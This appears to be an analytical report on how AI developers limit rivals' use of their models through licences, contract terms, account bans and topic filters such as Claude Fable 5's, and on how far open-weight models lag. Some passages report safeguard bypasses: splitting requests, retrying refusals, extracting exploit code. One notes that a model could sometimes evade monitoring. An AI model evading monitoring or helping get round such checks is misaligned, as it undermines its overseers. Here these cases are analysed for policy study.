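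Safety research is harder to fit into these categories. In Anthropic's August study, agents running on Claude developed training methods that made open-weight models less deceptive. An outside group that repeated the study would be using Claude to develop general-purpose language models, which Anthropic's rules forbid without its written permission. Anthropic published the study's software for others to use, so punishing the group would be odd. But a university lawyer might still tell a research group to wait for permission that a less scrupulous company wouldn't ask for.

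### What open-weight licences allow

Many open-weight licences allow developers to train competing models on a model's outputs, which the terms of closed services forbid. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and stated explicitly that this included distillation. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also doesn't restrict the use of a model's outputs. A rival may therefore train its own model on the outputs of gpt-oss-120b, but not on those of OpenAI's closed models.

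Other licences attach conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta has permitted this since Llama 3.1, released in 2024, but anyone who distributes the improved model must give it a name that starts with "Llama". Google's terms for Gemma 3 treat a model trained to imitate Gemma as a derivative of it, so the new model's developer must pass on Google's restrictions on use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large products to display the model's name, which does little to hinder a rival.

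A company that wants to stay within the rules can therefore use an open-weight model as a teacher, as Thinking Machines reportedly did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's skills could reach Thinking Machines without the company breaking any agreement with Anthropic.

### Closing accounts and claiming damages

The quickest remedy is to close the account. Anthropic can suspend a business customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rules. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice, so it never has to prove a rival did anything wrong. OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 also allowed suspension for a violation, but OpenAI could end the contract early only if the customer failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days, went out of business, or became insolvent.

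A developer may find it harder to notice a breach when it sells through another company. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally can't see what customers send or receive when they use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. But for models that it designates as "Covered Models", it may keep and review customers' data for safety, even if it previously promised a customer not to keep any.

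Suing for damages looks unpromising under Anthropic's commercial terms. They exclude lost profits, which would be most of what Anthropic loses when a copier builds a competing product. They also limit total damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. In the earlier estimate, MiniMax would have paid about $1.6 million for its exchanges with Claude. If it had paid all of this under the commercial terms within 12 months, Anthropic could win at most another $1.6 million. The data would then have cost MiniMax $3.2 million in total, which is still cheap for a company that trains large models.

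A copier can't be sure of that limit, however. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that a contract can't limit liability for deliberate injury, though it can limit liability for breach of contract alone. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, so a copier that opened accounts under false names might face an uncapped fraud claim. The consumer terms limit only Anthropic's own liability, so they don't cap what a copier with individual accounts might owe.

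OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let it claim more in damages. A customer that broke the rule on competing models could be liable for OpenAI's lost profits, and the 12-month limit didn't apply to wilful misconduct, which would probably include training a competing model on millions of stored replies.

Most of these disputes would go to a private arbitrator after a period of negotiation, but both companies can ask a court for an injunction. An order to stop using the copied model would reduce spillover by taking away some of the rival's speed-up, whereas damages would leave that speed-up intact. But the court would need jurisdiction over the rival. China has joined the New York Convention, under which its courts should normally enforce foreign arbitration awards, but no treaty obliges them to enforce an American injunction. The developer would also have to prove that whoever opened the accounts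 was acting for the rival.

### Copyright, trade secrets and hacking laws

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, argues that many of these clauses may be unenforceable, even against a company that courts can reach, and that bans on competition are harder to defend legally than bans on harmful use. Henderson and Lemley noted that developers had suspended accounts, but that none had sued for damages or an injunction over the terms.

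The developer probably has no copyright in the outputs it wants to protect. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so text that a model writes by itself generally isn't copyrighted. Anthropic and OpenAI also transfer whatever rights they have in the outputs to the customer. Anthropic does this only if the customer complies with its terms, so a copier may not own the replies it collected. But if nobody holds a copyright in those replies, Anthropic can't sue for copyright infringement.

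The lack of copyright could undermine the contract claim too. When the social network X sued the data company Bright Data for collecting users' posts, a federal judge in California dismissed the contract claims in 2024, partly because they would have given X something like a private copyright over posts it didn't own. Henderson and Lemley think courts may extend this reasoning to AI contracts. An AI developer could answer that its service isn't a public website and that its customers agreed to the terms when they signed up.

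Trade-secret law may protect hidden reasoning better than ordinary answers. A developer can hardly claim that answers it sells to millions of people are secret, but it does try to conceal reasoning traces. American law allows a competitor to take a product apart to see how it works, unless the competitor uses improper means such as deception, which could include using false accounts.

The scale of collection might also matter legally by itself. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a competitor might have taken a trade secret by using software to collect millions of insurance quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could similarly argue that 13 million Claude answers reveal a secret even if a few do not. That comparison is untested for language models, and building a model from answers is much less direct than building a price database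 from quotes.

In a closer case, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in 2025 for allegedly tricking the system into revealing its hidden instructions. The instructions are only about a page of text, which a judge can read and compare. To prove distillation, however, a developer would have to show that a rival's parameters came partly from its own model, which is difficult even with access to the rival's records.

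Computer-misuse law gives account bans more force. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself make access illegal, but that continuing after the owner has explicitly revoked permission can. A copier that returns under new names after a ban therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that has only broken the terms.

### Cutting off competitors

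Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. According to *Wired*, Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had violated Anthropic's terms by using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that developers routinely test one another's models to compare them and improve safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for those purposes. The dispute was over the use of Claude as a tool, which a ban on distillation alone wouldn't have covered.

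GPT-5 came out within days of the news. The timing shows how late a cut-off can come, since the developer has to notice the use first. It is little evidence of how useful Claude had been, because GPT-5 was already nearly finished.

Companies also lose access because of who buys them. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced its direct supply of Claude to the coding company Windsurf amid reports that OpenAI would acquire it. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to end access for Cursor, another coding company, after it was bought by SpaceX, which also owns xAI. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Neither decision required evidence that the customer had copied anything, and both affected programmers who had no part in the deals. Those programmers could still use the same models through other products, so the decisions mainly hurt the coding companies.

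In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover ownership. It had already refused to serve customers in China, but a Chinese company could open an account through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. The new rule excluded any company if companies based in unsupported regions owned more than 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons. A company with 49 per cent Chinese ownership could still qualify, however much influence its Chinese owners had.

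Unauthorised resellers help excluded customers get around such rules. They hold accounts in permitted countries and charge customers to pass on their requests. Anthropic's terms forbid resale without approval, and OpenAI's forbid buying or selling API keys. The reseller has agreed to these terms, but its customers may never have seen them. Many customers are ordinary programmers with no interest in copying a model, but their requests can make a copier's traffic harder to recognise. A reseller could also store its customers' conversations and sell them as training data.

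### What governments have added

The White House issued a statement on distillation in April 2026, and the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their joint advisory in September. An advisory can help companies recognise copying and give their accusations official backing, but it creates no new offence and imposes no penalty on a company that ignores it.

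Stronger measures are available, though China has threatened to retaliate against them. The US government can place a company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also forbids customers to use the service for the benefit of any company on that list. The United States added Zhipu to the list in January 2025. If Anthropic's accusation about GLM-5.3 is correct, the listing didn't prevent Zhipu from copying American models, though it may have made copying slower or more expensive.

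### Do the terms slow only those who obey them?

Suppose two rivals each need 30 months to reach a dangerous capability with their own models, or 28 with help from the cautious developer's better model. The terms forbid both from using it. The careful rival obeys and reaches the capability at month 30, while the careless one uses the model anyway and reaches it at month 28. The safety work ends at month 24, so the margin before the first rival arrives is +4 months, the same as it would be without the terms. Their only effect is to put the careful rival two months behind the careless one.

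If the careless rival has to hide what it is doing, it may get only half the benefit and arrive at month 29, for a margin of +5. If it obeys the terms, the margin is +6. So the terms can help even when careless companies break them, provided that having to hide reduces the benefit enough.

The example assumes that careful companies obey contracts and careless ones don't. There is some reason to expect this, since a company that ignores an inconvenient contract may also ignore an inconvenient safety test. But companies have other reasons to obey, and the largest usually have the most to lose. They have assets that a court can seize, business customers who ask where a model came from, and employees who may later work for the company whose model was copied. xAI received a failing safety grade, but it is an American company that Anthropic could sue in the United States. A careful developer in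 China can't get permission to use Claude however well it behaves.

A company that Anthropic already excludes also has less to lose by breaking the rules. If Anthropic discovers that an American rival is copying Claude, it can close accounts that the rival's staff use every day. A Chinese developer working through false accounts loses only those accounts, and replaces them. Excluding a whole country may therefore keep out companies that would have obeyed the rules and remove the main penalty for those that wouldn't.

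The dispute over OpenAI's access is a reason not to rely too much on the fear of losing an account to deter violations. If Anthropic's account is right, a large company with business customers and much to lose broke the terms anyway, and the immediate penalty was losing most of its access to a competitor's model while keeping its own. The companies with the most to lose from a lawsuit also tend to have good models already, so they give up little by obeying. A company with plenty of chips, a weaker model and no assets in the United States has more to gain from Claude and less to fear from breaking its terms.

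## Withholding research help from outside users: Claude Fable 5 and other restricted releases

A contract that bars customers from building competing models works only if they obey it or the developer notices the breach. In June 2026 Anthropic added a technical barrier to its newest model, Claude Fable 5. The barrier depended on the subject of a request, so in principle it could also stop a rival that had opened an account under a false name.

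### The hidden version

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations. Section 1.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes Fable's new safeguards. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

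Anthropic treated requests for help with building leading language models differently. In the original section 1.5, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, Anthropic wrote that Fable would answer these requests itself, but less well and without notifying the user. It named three possible methods: changing the request before it reached the model, adding a *steering vector* (a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small number of parameters to change how the model handled such work.

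Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If 0.1 per cent of organisations sent all the affected requests, and used Claude as much as the average customer, the measure would weaken the responses to about 30 per cent of their requests. If they used Claude ten times as much as the average customer, the figure would be about 3 per cent.

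Anthropic's stated reason was the worry from its February risk report that it might speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It added that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that a technical measure would also work against "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

### Which work the filter covers

Anthropic has never published a full list of what it restricts, but it gives the same three examples in both versions of section 1.5: pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares text and feeds it to a model during the first and largest stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which divides a training run among many chips; and machine-learning accelerators, which are chips designed for machine-learning calculations.

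| Type of work | What Anthropic says in section 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining pipelines | Restricted |
| Distributed training infrastructure | Restricted |
| Design of machine-learning accelerators | Restricted |
| Ordinary coding | Almost all unaffected (original version) |
| Other AI development and research | Almost all unaffected (revised version) |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, safety tests | Not mentioned |

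Restrictions on research help are clearly aimed at a company that wants to spread its next model's training over 10,000 chips, not at a student who trains a model to recognise cats. A university group that trains a small language model from scratch to study how deception develops is harder to classify, because it needs a pretraining pipeline but isn't doing frontier development.

### The reversal

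Protests began within hours of the release. Anthropic announced late on 10 June that it would openly route these requests to Opus 4.8 too, according to Understanding AI. It revised the system card the next day.

According to the revised section 1.5 of the card (Anthropic, 2026), Opus 4.8 automatically answers flagged requests in Claude's apps, and users learn which model replied. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen automatic fallback. Anthropic removed the estimate of 0.03 per cent and didn't replace it. It wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

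Anthropic originally hid the measure to keep it narrow. When a filter is visible, a rival can send many versions of a request, record which ones trigger the notice, and learn which wording avoids it. To withstand this, a visible filter has to flag a wider range of requests, including some harmless ones. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said that hidden safeguards can be "targeted more narrowly", which allowed a quick release with very few false alarms. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

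The reversal probably also made the filter less effective against rivals. Before it, a rival might have spent days on subtly bad code without knowing why it was bad. Now an engineer who sees the notice can immediately send the same request to another company's model.

### Objections to the secrecy and to the restriction

Secretly weakening Fable's answers could damage honest research. Suppose an academic asks Fable to implement a new training method, gets deliberately worse code, and concludes that the method doesn't work. She might publish that conclusion, and nobody would know that Anthropic's safeguard had caused the failure. Critics also worried that people who test models and publish comparisons could mistake a weakened answer for Fable's real ability.

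Nathan Lambert's launch-day article for Interconnects was largely about the secrecy. He thought Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, and asked, "why isn't there a classifier to downgrade AI research requests?" Anthropic then introduced one. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Goldman reports that Dean Ball also attacked the secrecy, writing that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

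The reversal couldn't satisfy people who objected to the restriction itself, such as Willison, Jeremy Howard and Behnam Neyshabur. They complained that Anthropic denied others a use of the model that it kept for itself, and Anthropic still denies them that use.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has legitimate commercial and safety reasons to keep rivals from building frontier models with Fable, but that it should never have hidden the restriction. He argues that users who know a model may secretly give them worse answers will suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd. He would prefer a visible filter, even one that triggered ten times as often.

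Anthropic's commercial and safety motives are hard to separate. Anthropic calls the original measure "competitive use safeguards" in the table of contents of its system card. A comment published with Mowshowitz's article suggests that Anthropic probably trained the model on internal documents, so unrestricted help could reveal trade secrets. This is speculation, but if true, it would give Anthropic another reason to limit such help, whether or not it considered its rivals careless.

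### Why Fable disappeared for most of June

Soon after the reversal, a US government order made Fable unavailable for reasons unrelated to AI research. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order didn't explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

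According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code.

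Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Most of the public detail about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the bypass look minor.

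Rivals had no official access to Fable for about 18 days. If a better model makes a rival 7 per cent faster, as in the example, losing it for 18 days would delay the rival by little more than a day. The order also stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model, so it could have slowed Anthropic, the cautious developer, as much as its rivals.

### Work that the filters flag by mistake

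At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure covered only the filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, because the restriction on AI development still operated in secret. After the reversal, Mowshowitz's rough personal estimate was that about 5 per cent of ordinary queries triggered a filter. He couldn't ask Fable about its own system card, for example, though Opus 4.8 handled those questions well. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

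Anthropic has published less about errors in the AI-development filter. It says on a help page that this filter and the ones for biology and distillation had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026, but it gives no figures. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company charges for requests that these three filters stop before the model has written anything, so an honest researcher blocked by mistake is still charged.

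Even a low error rate can mean that most flags are wrong, because so few requests are about frontier development. Suppose 3,000 of every 10 million requests (0.03 per cent) are, and the filter catches them all. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it will stop about 10,000 legitimate requests, more than three for every correct flag.

### Whether the filter shut out Chinese developers

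Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic named foreign adversaries as the filter's main target. He thinks terms of service and account bans are almost useless against them. Anthropic already excluded Chinese companies, so the filter mattered only for those that got access anyway.

No published evidence seems to show how many outside users the filter stopped. Even if it works perfectly, they can still get an answer from Opus 4.8, which was good enough to run the agents in Anthropic's August safety study.

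Competing developers may also want other things from Claude more than help with pretraining. In February, Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of collecting Claude's answers on coding, reasoning and tool use. A filter for questions about training infrastructure would miss nearly all of this, though Anthropic's separate filter for distillation might catch some of it. Lambert guesses that developers can't fully prevent users from extracting a model's reasoning without making the model much less intelligent. OpenAI's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are some evidence against this, since the best attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

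### Why most coding help remains available

Suppose engineers at a rival company are building software to train a model on 10,000 chips. In one week they ask Fable to write a log reader, test a settings menu, restart crashed jobs, chart the results and divide the model among the chips. Only the last request is clearly about frontier development, since engineers at a bank could have sent the others.

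In the earlier example, coding is half of the rival's work. The rival's own model makes it twice as fast and the cautious developer's model 2.5 times as fast, which moves the rival's arrival from month 30 to month 28. Now suppose the filter flags a fifth of the coding, and the rival uses its own model for that part. Work that took 100 days before AI then takes

50 + 40/2.5 + 10/2 = 71 days.

The work would take 75 days with only the rival's own model, 71 using the better model with the filter, and 70 with full access to it. The filter therefore delays the rival by 12 days, to month 28.4 (30 × 71/75), compared with a two-month delay if the developer withheld the model entirely. If the rival can use Opus 4.8 for the flagged work, and Opus is better than its own model, the filter delays it even less.

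The filter could matter more if the flagged work is the rival's bottleneck. A company whose large training runs keep failing may be stuck for months on a problem that takes up only a small part of its coding time. If Fable could solve that problem and weaker models couldn't, the filter would withhold the most valuable help.

The filter may also catch more than a fifth of the coding. The classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. An agent that opens a rival's pretraining code to fix an unrelated bug could therefore trigger the filter. The rival could avoid this by copying the relevant lines into a separate folder, though this would take some time.

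Users can also try to get around a filter by splitting a forbidden task into permitted pieces. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next model's system card, describes how the testing company Trajectory Labs tried this on the cybersecurity filter. In 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, the company never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Its most promising attempts relied on splitting, but weaker models could have handled the pieces too. Splitting would probably hinder a rival AI developer less than it hinders an attacker, because programmers normally build large systems through many small changes. The rival would still lose Fable's help with designing the system as a whole.

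In METR's uplift pilot, people worked much faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, which is further evidence that outside users can still get useful help. METR may have had special access, but the task involved fine-tuning, which isn't among the kinds of work Anthropic says it restricts.

### Restrictions on later models

Anthropic has kept the filter on AI development and extended it to more models. The help page on billing, which covers both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, still includes the restriction, and Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have it too. The introduction to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, mentions only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields, and the card has no counterpart to the earlier section 1.5.

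A customer who gets a refusal can usually send the request to another Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also have classifiers that can decline requests, though not necessarily the one for AI development. If Anthropic puts that classifier on each new leading model, Opus 4.8 may remain the best Claude model without it. Each release would then widen the gap between what Anthropic's researchers can use for frontier development and what the company lets others use for it.

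OpenAI had different priorities for GPT-6 Astra. The launch summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards against cyberattacks and against harmful actions by the model itself, but no filter on rivals' AI research. The main defence OpenAI has described for GPT-6.2 Astra protects hidden reasoning, so it doesn't stop an engineer from using the model to repair a training script.

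No developer seems to have published a measurement of how much such a filter slows a rival. Anthropic's 0.03 per cent was an estimate of affected traffic, made before the filter became visible. Anthropic could run a better test by giving some of its own engineers Fable with the filter and others Fable without it, then comparing how long they take to build a training system.

### Four ways to hold back a model

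Developers can also restrict who gets a model or when. The table compares four such restrictions, using the same example of a rival that arrives at month 28 with full access and at month 30 with none.

| Restriction | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main costs | Rival arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Requests that look like frontier development | Most coding, and older models | Honest users get refusals | Month 28.4 |
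| Vetted partners only | Use by anyone not on the list | Use by partners, and borrowed or stolen access | Most outside researchers lose access | Month 30, or 28 if the rival is a partner |
| Release two months late | All outside use for two months | All use afterwards | Customers and outside researchers wait | Month 28.1 |
| Internal use only | All authorised outside use | Theft, and ideas that leak | No sales, and less outside scrutiny | Month 30 |

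These figures assume that no other company sells an equally good model without the restriction. If one does, the rival arrives at month 28 in every row. Fable 5.1 was the most capable public model when it came out, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, but OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

Anthropic limited its earlier Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software, because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The restriction wasn't meant to prevent spillover, and the choice of partners reflects that. They include Google, which builds some of the strongest competing models, as well as Amazon and Microsoft.

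A list designed to prevent spillover would have to leave out such companies, even though they run much of the software that Glasswing is meant to protect. Anthropic could instead give a company's security team, but not its AI researchers, access to the model and check usage records for misuse. Anthropic would still depend on the company to keep the two groups apart. A list also doesn't reliably block outsiders, as the unauthorised access to Mythos showed.

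Since September, Anthropic has offered limited access to Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code and suggests repairs but doesn't let them give the model other work. A developer could perhaps offer safety research help through a similar product that tests a customer's model for deception but won't write training code. Anthropic also verifies biologists so that they can use Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards, and planned a similar programme for cybersecurity, but named none for AI safety researchers.

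OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A delay of a few days makes almost no difference to a rival. OpenAI held back Astra's most advanced cybersecurity skills for longer. It planned to give them first to a group of testers and then, OpenAI wrote, to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

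Lambert estimates that Anthropic waited at least two months after training before it released Fable, though he based this on the launch of the original Mythos and calls it an imperfect measure. Anthropic said it had spent the previous few months improving the safeguards. Its staff used the model extensively before release, so the delay also gave the company a head start.

A single two-month delay gains only about four days in the example, because the rival has the model for the remaining 26 months. If the developer delays every new model by two months, a rival that depends on those models always uses one that is two months out of date. The total gain then depends on how much each new model improves on the last. Outside safety researchers would be equally far behind.

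A developer that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't sell research help to rivals or give them outputs to copy. Anthropic has kept Model 2 internal, although its reasons are unclear. The developer gives up sales of the model, but it can still use the model to build a weaker one that it does sell.

Someone might also steal the model. Anthropic wrote in June that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The thief could then also use the model for AI research without any filter. OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of Astra and tightened access to them while the model was still internal. These measures don't affect outside researchers or honest customers, so a developer has good reason to adopt them whatever it decides about release.

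Internal use carries other risks even if nobody steals anything. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Astra, had people ready to stop dangerous work, and limited the model's use as a coding agent until it passed behavioural tests. It also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to try. If a company never releases such a model, fewer outsiders can look for these problems, but the company may still rely on the model to build its successor.

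## How much time a restriction gains when open-weight models follow

Restricting a closed model delays rivals at most until an open-weight model can do the same research work. Anthropic can filter what outsiders do with Fable and keep Model 2 for its own staff, but it can't stop another company from releasing the weights of a model that is nearly as good. A rival that has lost access to Claude can then download that model and use it for anything, including the pretraining work that Fable's filter blocks.

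### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or repair a weak safeguard, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A filter like Fable's can't restrict people who run the weights themselves, because it runs on the seller's computers.

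A developer can train a model to refuse some requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, testers at UK AISI got past the refusal by trying a few more times, without needing to reverse the training.

Honest users also value developers' lack of control over open-weight models. They can run a model privately, no company can change it, and some safety research needs the weights. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that AI researchers he knows kept using Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 for weeks after its release, partly because it was fast and partly because it had "no rollbacks" when they worked on frontier AI systems. His account suggests that some researchers already prefer an open model to stronger closed ones for this work.

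Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A rival with little money may therefore lose less by switching to an open model than the difference in ability suggests.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on its capability index and counted back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

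This standard is generous because Epoch recalculates the scores many times from resampled test results and treats the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

The choice of estimate matters when converting months into capability. The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, when Epoch AI found that progress accelerated, so a four-month gap should equal 5 points. But when Epoch measured the gap in points directly, it averaged 8 (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11). At 15 points a year, 8 points takes 6.4 months, which fits the stricter estimate better.

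By the earlier rule of 9 per cent per point, a researcher would work about 1.5 times as fast with a model that is 5 points better, and about twice as fast with one that is 8 points better. The rule probably overstates the effect, but the difference between the two estimates of the gap is large even if it does.

The lag also depends on the test. These are estimates for a single open model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026:

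| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The first figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The CAISI figures come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

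More recent estimates cover only particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity as of October, and a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly as of September.

All these figures measure the age of closed models that open models have already matched, but a developer deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know how long open models will take to match that one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post (scaling01, 2026), estimates both. It puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. If past trends continue, though, Chinese developers would need 8.6 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which was an unusually big advance. The second estimate extrapolates from a few releases, and Mythos Preview's score on the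 index is itself an estimate.

### The lag on AI research tasks

No one seems to have published a lag for AI research as a whole. The closest evidence comes from narrower tests such as KernelBench, which involves writing kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run fast on a chip. Researchers need kernels to test new designs cheaply. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on this test 37 days after Fable 5's launch.

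Open models have sometimes taken much longer to match closed ones on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, they took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 then followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by only four months, though it didn't fully catch up.

A rival that mainly needs faster kernels may therefore go without help for only a few weeks after losing access to Fable. Nobody knows how long the gap would last for a rival that needs help with week-long research projects.

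### Why the true gap may be larger

Developers can tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones, plausibly because their developers do more of this tuning. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included some private tests.

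PortBench, one of CAISI's private tests, measures something close to the engineering help a rival would want. A model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and CAISI scores the result with hidden checks. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44, compared with 61 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80 for Mythos Preview. By contrast, all four scored between 95 and 98 per cent on a publicly available school mathematics contest.

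The choice of test can greatly change how Kimi K3 compares with other models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in a comparison of web-page coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from a test on 41 known software flaws. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

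The published lag also leaves out closed developers' internal models, so the cautious developer's real lead is larger, but this doesn't make a restriction on the models it sells any more effective.

UK AISI thinks it also erred slightly in the other direction, underestimating the open models because it didn't adjust its setup to get the best out of them.

### What produces the lag

Having fewer chips should put open developers further behind, but distillation and published methods should help them catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Epoch also estimates that Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Moonshot might have saved compute by distilling other models, using published methods or finding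 better methods itself.

scaling01 observes that leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain some of this. But it is also easier to catch up when somebody else has shown what works, and the index uses the sort of public tests that developers can tune for.

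Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is similarly hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain it. That could be so if closed models refused most requests for attack code, leaving few examples to distill. Or Moonshot may not have trained the model much for hacking.

The lag alone can't show how much of the open developers' progress is spillover. Suppose they are four months behind now. If they would have been ten months behind without help from closed models, spillover has saved them six months, but if they would have been five months behind, it has saved them one.

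The best index score has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024, yet in May 2026 open models were only about a month further behind than Epoch's earlier average lag. Open developers must therefore have become almost twice as fast too. They could have done this by using closed models, their own models, or more chips and staff.

### Whether the lag grew after June 2026

If closed models help open developers a lot, restricting that help should lengthen the lag. Anthropic began to filter AI research requests in June 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation in the autumn. Comparing the lag before and after these changes could test this.

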